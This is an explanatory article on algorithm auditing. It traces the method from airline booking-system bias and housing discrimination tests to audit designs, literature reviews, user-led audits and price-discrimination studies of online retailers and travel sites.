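# Algorithm Auditing as a Research Field, from Platform Feeds to Prices and Bias

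## What an algorithm audit is and where the method came from

An algorithm audit is an empirical study that tests a working algorithm for harmful behaviour. The algorithm may rank search results, set a price, choose who sees an advertisement or score a job applicant. Most auditors work from outside the company that runs the system. They choose inputs, record outputs and infer how the system behaves. Researchers in computing, economics, communication and journalism use the method. The method comes from field experiments that measured racial discrimination in housing and hiring. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed adapting those experiments to internet platforms.

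### The SABRE booking system

American Airlines began working with IBM on a computerised reservation system, SABRE, in 1951 and launched it in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States could book seats on most airlines through a SABRE terminal. American's employees learned that users tended to pick the first flight on the list even when a better one appeared further down. A group inside the company began adjusting the list to favour American's own flights, a practice it called "screen science". According to Sandvig and colleagues, agents and competitors noticed that the top flight was often an American one that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives.

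An airline that owned a booking system could add a "penalty" of, say, 30 minutes to every rival flight, according to *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a federal appeals court judgment on these systems. The court imagined a customer who wants to leave Denver for New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at noon and United has one at 12:25, but an agent using United's system sees United's flight first. The screen had room for only eight flights, so a few such adjustments could push a rival onto a second screen that the agent might never open. A seemingly small advantage in each search apparently brought the owners millions of dollars in extra revenue. American had the widest reach, since 43% of travel agencies, measured by revenue, used its system.

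American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny any of this. He told Congress that the preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created" SABRE. Sandvig and colleagues use the term "Crandall's complaint" for the question of why anyone would build and run an expensive algorithm without tilting it in their own favour.

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, issued a rule on computer reservation systems. Audit researchers remember it for a clause requiring each system's operator to disclose, to anyone who asked, the criteria for ordering flights, the weight of each criterion and the programmers' specifications. The rule also banned biased displays, with an exception for certain foreign airlines. The ban lapsed on 31 July 2004. By then US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and the Department of Transportation's *Computer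 Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) treated that ownership as the main reason for regulating them. The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), allows a booking site to favour an airline if a notice at the top of the results discloses it.

SABRE's bias was discovered because competitors had a reason to look for it and everyone saw much the same screen. When a platform shows each user a different page, one person's experience cannot reveal a pattern. Sandvig and colleagues therefore wanted a systematic statistical test of the kind social scientists already used.

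### Matched testers and fictitious letters

In an audit study, researchers or their helpers go through a real process, such as renting a flat, to see how the people in charge treat applicants who differ in one trait. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the practice to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups had no civil rights statutes to enforce and used evidence of discrimination to persuade. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid for a national test.

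*Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reports on 3,264 audits in 40 metropolitan areas. About 300 Black and 300 white testers worked in pairs, one Black and one white, of the same sex and matched as closely as possible on age, general appearance, income and family size. In each audit, both testers visited the same rental or estate agent, which the researchers had drawn at random from newspaper advertisements, and asked for identical housing. Each tester then filled in a standard form alone, and the two could not compare notes until testing in their area was over.

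Rental agents favoured the white tester on housing availability in 48% of audits and the Black tester in 21%. HUD used the difference, 27 percentage points, as its measure of discrimination; for house sales the difference was 15 points. The subtraction matters because two people who visit the same office at different times will be treated differently for reasons unrelated to race, such as a flat having just been taken or the agent being in a hurry. These differences should favour each tester about equally often, and so cancel out. For example, rental agents shook hands with only the white tester in 4% of audits and with only the Black tester in another 4%, a net difference of zero.

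The survey's estimates for individual cities were imprecise. In house sales, the estimate was 32% for Akron, Ohio, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%, and 7% for Albany, New York, with an interval from −19% to 33%, so the two areas may not have differed. HUD wanted national and regional figures, and it has kept collecting them about once a decade. HUD's *Housing Discrimination Study* (1991) reports 3,800 audits from 1989 by essentially the same method, and the fourth national study, HUD's *Housing Discrimination Against Racial And Ethnic Minorities 2012*, covered 28 metropolitan areas.

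When tests are done in person, even well-trained testers always differ in more than one respect, and those who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it. In a correspondence test, researchers instead write to employers or landlords as fictitious applicants and vary only a signal such as the name, though how well a name signals race and nothing else is disputed. In the best-known case, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and applicants with white-sounding names heard back more often. Researchers can assign the names to résumés at random, which allows a causal conclusion because any gap in replies must then come from either the name or chance.

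Correspondence tests offer that control, but they cover only one stage of a longer process, usually the invitation to interview. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 hiring audits in which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback.

Audit researchers also kept their results simple, often just comparing percentages. Sandvig and colleagues attribute this to lawyers' use of audit studies as evidence in discrimination suits, where a judge can follow a coin toss and two percentages without trusting a statistical model.

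### From many landlords to one platform

A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is across many landlords, not whether a particular landlord discriminates. Some designs cannot identify individual offenders, because each landlord or employer receives only one of the two applications being compared. Cherry and Bendick call the result "villainy without villains", and Vecchione and colleagues draw on their history of the method.

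An algorithm audit usually has a named target. Sandvig and colleagues gave practical reasons for this. Google's share of web search was as high as 98% in some countries, so a study of "all search engines" would in effect be a study of Google. Platforms also differ in their interfaces and account rules, so researchers have to build much of their software for one platform at a time. Sandvig and colleagues compared auditing to investigative reporting or a prosecution, and expected companies to fight back.

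The change of target also changes the sample, which now consists of queries, accounts and moments in time. A sound result supports a claim about one system during the test. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, point out that these systems change constantly, often without announcement, so an accurate finding can go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Five designs

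Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to run such a test. The methods differ in how much the researcher controls and in whose experience the data reflect.

In a **code audit**, the researcher reads the system's source code. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, considers this useful for learning what objective a machine-learning system optimises. Code is a poor guide to discrimination because no programmer writes a line telling the system to treat one race worse. Problems may appear only when the code runs on particular data. After Reddit published much of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part did, and some settled the question by running data through it and checking the output. Publishing code can also help spammers, so Reddit kept one portion secret.

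A **noninvasive user audit** asks people about their ordinary use of a platform, or collects their search queries and results with their consent. It records what real users see, but researchers cannot easily tell why users see it, because they have not varied anything. If poorer users get worse search results, the cause may be their location, their earlier clicks or the words they type. The sample must also include enough people from each relevant group. Self-reports add errors, many of which researchers can avoid by using software that saves the page automatically.

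A **scraping audit** sends repeated queries to a platform and stores the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method in 2014 to count 76,897 micro-genres of film in Netflix's recommendation system. Scraping works well for public information and large volumes of data. But the queries do not imitate a user's behavior, so the responses may not match what any actual person sees. Without random assignment, the audit also cannot establish what caused the results.

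In a **sock puppet audit**, the researcher writes programs that pose as users. This is the audit design most similar to the correspondence test. Two accounts can be identical except for one trait or habit, including traits that volunteers might not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. A drawback is that automated accounts have difficulty mimicking real behaviour, as *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) notes. A sock puppet can show that a certain history leads to certain recommendations, but not how many people have that history. The design also involves deception, and its legality in the United States was doubtful in 2014.

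The **crowdsourced audit** replaces the programs with people, either paid or volunteer. They might run the same set of searches from many countries and send in the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising of the five designs, partly because a person using a website is unlikely to break the rules against bots. Its drawbacks are cost and looser control, since participants have different devices and histories. Panigutti and colleagues group crowdsourcing with data donation, in which people hand over records of their everyday use, so the term now covers much of what the 2014 list called a noninvasive user audit.

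### Later changes to the list

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of published audits, added the "carrier puppet", a sock puppet whose actions affect the live system and may carry over to real users. The standard example is buying an advertisement. A researcher studying how a platform distributes job advertisements can place one and read the platform's report on who saw it, but doing so shows the advertisement to real people.

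In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) found the name confusing because no puppet does anything in these studies. They call the design "repurposing", since researchers turn the platform's functions to a new use. They also changed the distinction between scraping and sock puppets. Modern websites are so complicated that researchers often need an automated browser to collect even a non-personalised page, so the use of one no longer reveals much about a study. Urman and colleagues instead separate studies that model a user with particular characteristics (personalised scrapes) from those that don't (non-personalised scrapes). This distinction is better because it determines whether the results can provide evidence about personalisation, the practice of showing users different things because of who they are or what they did before.

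Their third change was to add a category for platform-led studies, which a company runs on its own system and publishes. These studies can use data and experiments that are unavailable to outsiders, but the company chooses what to test and what to release.

### The noise baseline

Housing researchers could cancel out chance differences in treatment by subtracting the cases that favored one tester from those that favored the other. A count of differing search results doesn't show which account was favored, so auditors use a second pair of accounts as a control instead.

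In a hypothetical audit, a researcher runs the same searches at the same moment from two identical accounts and finds that 6% of the results differ. The accounts cannot explain this difference, which may come from servers with slightly different copies of the index or from a new feature the company is testing on some users. This 6% is the noise baseline. The researcher then gives one account a treatment, such as a month of visits to luxury shops, and compares it with an untreated account. Now 9% of the results differ. The treatment accounts for about 3 percentage points of that, so reporting 9% as its effect would make it look three times as large.

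Sampling error makes the 3 points uncertain in turn. If each comparison covers 1,000 independent results, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 5.3 points. With 200 results in each comparison it runs from about −2 to 8, which is compatible with no effect at all. Even the figure of 1,000 may flatter the study. Ten results on one page tend to change together, so 100 searches with ten results each carry less information than 1,000 separate draws. A single pair of accounts has a further problem: one of them may have landed in some experiment of the platform's own. The remedy is to run many pairs and toss a coin for which account gets the treatment.

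The auditor also has to measure separately whether a difference above the noise is harmful. The shopper's extra 3 points might consist of more expensive goods, cheaper goods or the same goods in a different order.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcome

Unequal treatment, or "disparate treatment" in US law, means that a decision depends partly on a protected trait such as race or sex. Unequal outcome, or "disparate impact", means that groups fare differently even though the process uses only variables that look neutral.

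The airline systems can illustrate both, with carriers in place of people. A 30-minute penalty on every rival flight is unequal treatment, because two flights that are identical except for the carrier appear in different places on the screen. American could also choose ranking criteria, such as particular connecting points, that its own flights happened to meet. A test with two otherwise identical flights would then show no difference, but American would still come first more often.

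Matched pairs are therefore the right tool for detecting unequal treatment, but they can miss unequal outcomes completely. This seriously limits their use in algorithm audits, because many systems in fields such as hiring never receive race or sex as an input. Vecchione and colleagues observe that most algorithm audits concerned with discrimination measure outcomes instead. The auditor then needs a realistic population of cases that includes the groups' actual differences in schooling or experience, because the size of the gap depends on that population as well as on the algorithm. Vecchione and colleagues fault an audit of HireVue's hiring assessments on this point, because the consultancy that carried it out reported no bias but gave no details of the data behind the finding. A reader therefore cannot tell which applicants the finding applies to.

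Other audits compare error rates across groups, on the principle that results may differ between groups but everyone has a claim to an equally accurate assessment. Classic audit studies rarely attempted this because nobody knew how well a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

### Other things called audits

Scholars define "algorithm audit" differently. Bandy defines it as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system "for potential problematic behavior", which excludes simulations of hypothetical systems and interviews about how users perceive an algorithm. Metaxa and colleagues describe a method of repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output, a narrower definition that does not cover reading code. Vecchione and colleagues complain that almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit. In social science, an audit study is by definition an experiment,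 whereas many algorithm audits are only observational.

Algorithm audits only slightly resemble financial audits, in which an auditor checks a company's books against accepted standards. Sandvig and colleagues noted in 2014 that algorithms had no equivalent standards, so an auditor who finds a disparity must still argue that it is wrong.

Compliance audits are closer to financial audits. A firm commissions one to show that it meets a set of obligations. Goodman and Trehu's *Algorithmic Auditing* lists industry codes, conditions for immunity from liability, and regulation as settings for such audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires one every year from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Auditors under the Act start from the legal text, and the company must give them meaningful access to its algorithms and test environments. Academics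 and journalists choose their own questions and usually have only black-box access, which means they can choose inputs and see outputs but can't inspect the system itself. According to Panigutti and colleagues, most if not all published methods assume that the auditor is an outsider, so compliance auditors have to adapt them.

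## What the audit literature covers and who produces it

Any count of algorithm audits depends on how an audit is defined. Bandy found 62 published between 2012 and 2020, and Urman and colleagues found 176 in work up to the end of 2024. Both conducted systematic reviews, which involve searching a database with fixed terms, discarding irrelevant papers by title and abstract, and reading the rest in full.

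### Bandy's four kinds of problem

Bandy searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for papers that contained phrases such as "algorithmic bias" or cited one of three influential articles. The search produced 503 unique records, of which 87 looked like audits. Bandy added 36 papers from other sources, such as citations in the papers already collected, and kept 62 of the 123. Many of the added papers dated from 2015 or earlier, so the search terms probably favoured recent work. Among the rejected papers, 16 were about theory or methods, 13 tested systems the public never encounters (such as simulated recommenders), and 9 studied how people perceive an algorithm.

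Bandy sorted the 62 audits by the main problem each one investigated. Twenty-nine dealt with distortion, in which an algorithm's presentation of media misrepresents or hides an underlying reality. In Apple News, for example, three sources supplied 45% of the "Trending Stories". Another 21 dealt with discrimination, in which an algorithm treats or affects people differently because of a trait such as race, age or gender. One of these found that about eight in ten of the artists Spotify recommended were men.

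Seven audits dealt with misjudgement, meaning wrong predictions or classifications. In one, 183 Facebook users rated 40% of the details that data brokers held about them as "not at all accurate"; the brokers had listed some unemployed people as corporate executives. The last five dealt with exploitation, the inappropriate use of other people's content or of sensitive personal information. One found Wikipedia content on 81% of Google's result pages for trending queries.

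Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to reuse its text, so calling Google's use of it exploitation is a moral claim that the 81% figure cannot settle. Bandy's categories also overlap. A face-analysis system that makes more errors on darker-skinned women misjudges them, but Bandy classifies studies of such systems under discrimination.

To check the labels, a second coder independently classified 12 randomly chosen studies. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, came to only 0.42. The formula is

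κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. Suppose both coders had assigned labels at random, in the proportions of the final totals. They would have agreed about 35% of the time. A kappa of 0.42 would then mean that they really agreed on about 62%, or seven or eight studies out of 12.

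Bandy and the second coder discussed their differences, and Bandy revised the scheme. They then agreed on all 12 studies in a further set (κ = 1.0), but because the set was small, the 95% interval for the true rate of agreement extends down to about 74%.

### From shop prices to videos and chatbots

Urman and colleagues adopted most of Bandy's procedure and widened the search terms. They screened 3,590 papers, read 280 in full and kept 176. The annual number of audits was below five before 2017, above 20 from 2021, and above 30 in both 2023 and 2024.

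The table compares the subjects of the two reviews. Some studies in the second review fall under more than one heading, so its column adds up to 181.

| Subject of the audit | Studies to 2020 (of 62) | Studies to 2024 (of 176) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 25 (40%) | 78 (44%) |
| Recommendation | 8 (13%) | 55 (31%) |
| Advertising | 12 (19%) | 20 (11%) |
| Pricing or e-commerce | 5 (8%) | 10 (6%) |
| Computer vision | 5 (8%) | no such category |
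| Criminal justice | 4 (6%) | no such category |
| Generative AI | no such category | 13 (7%) |
| Other | 3 (5%) | 5 (3%) |

Between 2012 and 2016, the few audits were spread fairly evenly over online shops, advertising and search. They covered personalisation, the misrepresentation of social groups, and price discrimination, which means charging different customers different prices for the same item at the same time. The first audits of recommendation systems appeared in 2017, and search and recommendation have dominated since. Auditors began to focus more on the quality of information and, from 2020, on harmful content, the subject of 11 studies in 2023 alone. Audits of generative AI began to appear in 2023. Price discrimination has received little attention in recent years.

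Urman and colleagues counted 87 studies, about half the literature, that used non-personalised scraping, which cannot provide evidence about personalisation. Another 48 studies used personalised scraping and 32 used crowdsourcing. Ten repurposed a platform's own tools, all to study advertising. Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn each led one study.

Only one of the 176 studies was a code audit, and it examined open-source news apps. Large platforms seldom publish their code, and audits usually rely on outputs. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) is a recent exception. Bandy's earlier review found four code audits, two of them on criminal justice systems that the later review leaves out.

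Coverage of platforms is just as uneven. Google Search appears in 67 studies, YouTube in 31, Bing in 16, Twitter in 14 and Facebook in 13. Instagram, LinkedIn and Google Maps appear in one or two each. TikTok appeared in only five by the end of 2024, but researchers have studied it more since. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with sock puppets. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) covers TikTok's advertising and its profiling of minors.

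### Countries, languages and groups

The United States appears in 100 of the 176 studies. Germany comes next with 24, followed by the United Kingdom with 10, France with eight and Russia with seven. Brazil appears in five and India in no more than four. Another 44 studies mixed several countries without a clear selection.

Language coverage is even more uneven. English was an explicit focus of 132 studies, or 75%, although only about 49% of online content is in English. Fifteen studies focused on German, nine on Russian, and five on Mandarin, which has about 1.1 billion speakers. None focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million.

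These gaps limit what researchers can conclude about a platform as a whole. The same ranking algorithm may produce different results in two countries because it selects from different material. If a feed favours right-leaning posts in the United States, researchers cannot assume that it does so in a European country with six parties, or under an authoritarian government.

Urman and colleagues first searched only in English, which could have exaggerated the skew, so they also searched in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Mandarin. They found no empirical audits in those languages. Where researchers work explains part of the skew. Authors at American institutions contributed to 96 studies and authors at German ones to 32. But none of the 176 studies focuses on Switzerland, even though researchers there contributed to 15.

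Only 46 studies examined how an algorithm treats or portrays particular groups of people. Of these, 38 covered gender, and 32 of those used only two gender categories. Age and race were each covered in 17 studies, and 11 of the 17 studies of race covered only the United States. Five studies examined socio-economic position, three religion and three sexuality. In 2021 Bandy called for more work on intersectional subgroups, which combine two or more traits, yet 12 of the 38 gender studies examined no other trait.

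### What each definition leaves out

Urman and colleagues count a system as public-facing only if ordinary people can use it directly, which excludes face recognition used by the police. They had a good reason for this rule, since researchers almost anywhere can query Google, and so a lack of access cannot explain why some countries get so little study. But the rule also changes what researchers in the field appear to care about.

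Leaving out some kinds of audit can raise the share that concern distortion. In Bandy's list for 2019, 10 of the 22 audits concern distortion, or 45%. Without the four on computer vision and the three on criminal justice, the share rises to 10 out of 15, or 67%. Urman and colleagues report that distortion has made up over two-thirds of audits every year since 2018, but some of that share must come from how they selected audits. Their review does not include *Gender Shades*, the 2018 test of commercial face analysis that helped to establish the field.

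Urman and colleagues think they probably also missed many tests of generative AI, because the people who run these tests often don't call them algorithm audits. Deng, Wang and colleagues found in *WeAudit* (2025) that some companies use the term "red-teaming" when they ask users to look for harmful outputs. The 13 studies in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much chatbots and image generators are tested.

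A looser definition gives a much larger field. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count any independent assessment of a specific target that aims at accountability. They found 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 alone, including audits of training datasets, workshops with families affected by child-welfare software, and papers about auditing itself. But they searched mainly computing conferences and left out economics and sociology journals, as well as *Science* and *Nature*, so their count cannot be treated as an update of Bandy's 62.

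The newer review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) covers "system integration audits" and mixes studies of platforms and hiring tools with papers on governance. It does not extend the series beyond 2024.

### Journalists, campaigners and paid auditors

All these counts are based on academic publications, but many audits never become papers. Birhane and colleagues also examined work by journalists, advocacy groups, law firms, regulators and consultancies. They judged that journalists had achieved the most. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup, two American investigative outlets, led to legal and regulatory action, including the end of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Advocacy groups often went to court. In Idaho, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people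 with developmental disabilities.

Academic audits seldom came with a demand for change. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability". Birhane and colleagues' comparison of academic and journalistic audits favors journalism, though, because they set hundreds of papers, most of them obscure, against two of journalism's most prominent outlets. They also note that the effects of academic work tend to emerge slowly. Their cases show that a journalistic audit can force a change, but not that a typical one does.

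Paid auditing is harder to observe. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) divides auditors into first parties, who work for the company that owns the system; second parties, whom the company hires as contractors; and third parties, who have no contract with it. The study identified 438 people and 189 organisations with some connection to auditing. It received 152 survey responses, 56 from people who had taken part in an audit, and included ten interviews.

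Little auditing work reaches the public. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven provided some documentation and four provided results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Four in five had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 28 of 43 lacked a commitment from the audited company to fix problems within a set time.

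The published literature gives a misleading picture of who audits, because companies rarely publish their internal findings and outsiders, who have less access, write most of the papers. None of the first-party auditors reported lacking access to data or technical details, whereas half of the third-party auditors did. AlgorithmWatch argues in *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* that platforms often carry out the best audits because only they know who their users are and have unlimited access to the software.

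Ninety of the survey's 152 respondents were in the United States, and only one each was in Africa, Asia and South America. The survey also predates the main legal requirements for audits. Since then, the European Union's Digital Services Act has created steady work for large accounting firms, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) cites KPMG's 2024 audit of TikTok as an example. Legal duties may increase the number of audits without making them more informative. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of standards for forensic DNA software, warns of "audit washing", in which an audit technically meets a standard and lends credibility to a system it has not properly tested.

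### Audits led by users

Ordinary users sometimes find problems that experts overlook. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes cases in which people noticed odd behavior in a system they used, compared experiences and designed tests together. Unlike participants in a crowdsourced audit, these users decide for themselves what to investigate. After users noticed bias in how Twitter cropped photos, the company released the cropping code in 2021 and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate further harms.

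User participation in algorithm audits recalls the older audit studies, in which researchers often worked with the communities concerned, as Vecchione and colleagues point out. But *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) found little empirical work on how users take part in different kinds of audit.

Deng and colleagues built a website, WeAudit, to help users test image generators. A user can enter two prompts and compare the pictures side by side, look at examples from earlier expert audits, and file a report that explains what is harmful and to whom. Forty-five students at an American university used it to test Stable Diffusion, which is open-source, and filed 164 reports. Almost three-quarters of the reports compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until seeing that the pictures for "Indian people"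 were of much better quality.

Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry reviewed the results and found them useful. The study had no comparison group working without the website, so it cannot show how many of the problems the students would have found anyway. The 164 reports also do not show how often Stable Diffusion produces such pictures. Measuring that would require a systematic sample of prompts and outputs.

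The students' reports were less varied than supporters of user audits hope to get from people with varied lives. Of the 205 labels the students attached for affected groups, 69% were race or gender, traits that already get much of the attention in academic audits. The expert examples may have contributed to this, since students who viewed more of them filed more reports per prompt but often submitted close variations on what they had just seen.

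Deng and colleagues recruited 84 online workers to check the students' reports. On average, about 80% of those who checked a report said they could understand why its author found the output harmful. For a few reports, most of the checkers could not, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect that these reports came from students in marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. If so, a majority vote would discard observations that user audits are meant to collect.

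## Price audits of online shops, from 2012 to Instacart in 2025

A price audit tests whether an online shop charges customers different prices or shows them different goods, and on what basis. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, 2014) reports that Amazon briefly tested personalised prices for frequent shoppers in 2000, and that the travel site Orbitz once ranked expensive hotels higher for people with Apple computers but stopped after a month.

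### Four practices that look alike

In dynamic pricing, a price changes over time with demand, stock or competitors' prices. In a random price test, the company shows randomly chosen groups of customers different prices to learn how much people will pay. In price discrimination, as most people understand it, the price depends on something about the customer, such as a home address, a type of phone or past purchases. Price steering shows some customers more expensive products, or lists more expensive ones first, without changing the price of any product.

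| Practice | What two shoppers see at the same moment | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pricing | The same price | Simultaneous checks agree, but later checks differ from earlier ones |
| Random price test | Different prices | Even identical accounts can see different prices, and no trait predicts who pays more |
| Price discrimination by trait | Different prices | Identical accounts agree, and the price moves when the auditor changes one trait |
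| Price steering | One price per product, but a different selection or order | Products near the top of the page cost more for some accounts than for others |

Inconsistent terminology causes confusion. Hannak and colleagues use "price discrimination" broadly, to include random tests. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, by Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues (2013), limits the term to prices that depend on what a customer is willing to pay. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, now calls the use of personal data to set prices "personalized pricing", while state legislators prefer "surveillance pricing". Maryland's 2026 law uses "dynamic pricing", according to *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a guide to state rules by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

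### Crowdsourced price checks in 2012 and 2013

In 2012 Mikians and colleagues in Spain used fake shopper profiles to look for discrimination and steering. They found that prices for e-books and office equipment varied with the buyer's location, and that some prices depended on which website had sent the buyer to the shop.

To search more widely, the team built a browser extension called $heriff. A shopper highlighted a product's price and clicked a button. The extension sent the page's exact address to 14 computers around the world, which requested the page at almost the same time and reported the prices they received. The shopper saw the comparison immediately, which gave them a reason to keep using the tool. Between January and May 2013, 340 people in 18 countries made 1,500 checks on 600 websites. The researchers then chose 21 retailers where $heriff had detected price differences and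 collected prices for up to 100 products from each, every day for a week.

At most of these retailers, the price of a product varied by 10% to 30% between locations. A few cheap products cost three times as much in one place as in another. Finland was almost never the cheapest location, and buyers in the United States and Brazil tended to see lower prices than Europeans. Amazon charged the same prices throughout the United States, but its prices varied between countries. Home Depot's prices differed between American cities and were consistently higher in New York than in Chicago.

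Mikians and colleagues tried to rule out innocent explanations for the price gaps. They kept a product only if its gap was larger than the day's most extreme exchange rates could produce. They checked taxes and shipping by hand, though most shops add these only at the checkout. Repeating the measurements made it less likely that a short-lived test by the shop had caused the gap.

When location and time were held fixed, shops showed the same prices to a browser trained to look like a wealthy shopper's as to one trained to look like a bargain hunter's. Prices for Amazon's Kindle e-books did vary between logged-in users, but the team could not explain why.

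The results therefore show prices that vary by place. A shop may charge more in Finland because Finns will pay more, or because it faces higher costs or fewer competitors there. Mikians and colleagues accepted that an outsider generally cannot prove price discrimination without seeing the code that sets the price. The range of 10% to 30% comes from 21 shops that the team picked because they had already shown price differences, so it does not represent online shops in general.

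### Sixteen sites in 2014

Hannak and colleagues added duplicate control accounts to every test to get a baseline for noise. In the spring of 2014 they studied ten large American retailers (Best Buy, CDW, Home Depot, JCPenney, Macy's, Newegg, Office Depot, Sears, Staples and Walmart) and six travel sites (Cheaptickets, Expedia, Hotels.com, Orbitz, Priceline and Travelocity). They left out Amazon because so many merchants sell there. For each site they wrote 20 searches, such as "pillows" at JCPenney or a four-night stay in Paris.

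In the first experiment, 300 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, ran the searches in their own browsers. A hundred searched the retailers, a hundred looked for hotels and a hundred for rental cars. Their traffic passed through the researchers' server and included the shops' cookies, small files that sites use to recognise returning visitors. For every search, the server simultaneously sent two identical searches from browsers without cookies to measure the noise. All the searches came from one address in Boston, so location could not affect the results.

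The team used three measures to compare pages of results. The Jaccard index is the number of products that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either. Two pages of ten products that share eight score 8/12, or 0.67. Kendall's τ measures whether shared products come in the same order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Neither measure involves prices, so the team adapted a third from research on search engines:

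DCG = p₁ + p₂/log₂2 + p₃/log₂3 + … + p_k/log₂k

Here p₁ is the price of the first product on the page, p₂ that of the second, and so on, so expensive products near the top raise the total. Dividing by the total for the most expensive possible page gives a score of at most 1. Suppose a search returns three hotels at $300, $200 and $100. In that order, the total is 300 + 200 + 63 = 563. In reverse order, it is 100 + 200 + 189 = 489, and the score is 489/563, or 0.87. Because log₂2 equals 1, the first and second places count equally, so swapping only those two products does not change the score.

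On most sites, the prices shown to a participant and in a blank browser differed for fewer than 0.5% of products. Home Depot, Sears and many of the travel sites had higher rates, above the noise. Where prices differed, participants on average saw the higher one, and the gap was sometimes hundreds of dollars. One participant saw a hotel at $633 that was $565 in both blank browsers. Only Sears ordered products by price differently for participants, placing cheaper products nearer the top.

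Real people differ in too many ways for this experiment to reveal the cause. The second experiment used sock puppets that varied one feature at a time: operating system, browser, login status, clicks or purchases. To create purchase histories cheaply, the researchers booked hotel rooms that guests pay for on arrival. Over a week, one account on each hotel site reserved rooms averaging $329 a night and another reserved rooms averaging $108. The researchers later cancelled all the bookings.

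| Site | What changed | For whom | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Lower hotel prices | Logged-in members | About 5% of hotels, $12 cheaper on average |
| Travelocity | Lower hotel prices | iPhone users | About 5% of hotels, roughly $15 cheaper |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | Dearer hotels near the top | Groups chosen at random | No change in the price of any given hotel |
| Priceline | A different order, unrelated to price | Accounts that clicked on or booked cheap rooms | No change in prices |
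| Home Depot | Dearer products | Users of mobile browsers | Almost no overlap with desktop results on most days |
| Home Depot | Slightly higher prices | Android users | About 6% of products, by 41 cents on average |

On Expedia, an account never got the same search results as its identical twin, yet some accounts with different settings got identical results. For example, an account posing as a Chrome user matched one posing as a Firefox user, but not its own Chrome twin. The researchers suspected that Expedia was randomly assigning visitors to groups and using cookies to remember the assignments. They checked this with an account that deleted its cookies after every search. It moved among three groups, landing in them 62%, 21% and 9% of the time. Visitors in two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top of the results.

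Expedia confirmed the testing (Science News, 2014). Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the study, suggested that the company may have wanted to know whether people who see expensive hotels first tend to book them. If an auditor had used only one Chrome account and one Firefox account, the two could easily have landed in different test groups, and the auditor could have wrongly reported that Expedia steers people by browser.

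That mistake is more likely with the Travelocity result than with the others, because the browser test had only one simulated iPhone. But the other browsers gave matching results, so chance is not the most likely explanation. Home Depot may simply have built its mobile site separately. Hannak and colleagues still count the difference as personalisation because the customer's device triggers it.

Across both experiments, Hannak and colleagues reported some form of personalisation on nine of the 16 sites, though most of their tests with sock puppets found none. The price differences they could explain were discounts for members or iPhone users and a few cents extra for Android users. No site raised prices based on an account's clicks or bookings. The researchers could not rule out personalisation by other traits, and they could not explain the different prices for rental cars or some of what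 participants saw at Newegg and Sears. Expedia denied discriminating on rental car prices but could not explain the differences.

### Uber's surge prices and Amazon's sellers

In a 2015 study, Wilson and his colleagues Le Chen and Alan Mislove audited Uber, whose prices change by the minute. They simulated 43 copies of its phone app spread across downtown San Francisco and midtown Manhattan for four weeks. With so many copies in known places, they could tell whether a fare differed because of the customer's location or the time the customer checked.

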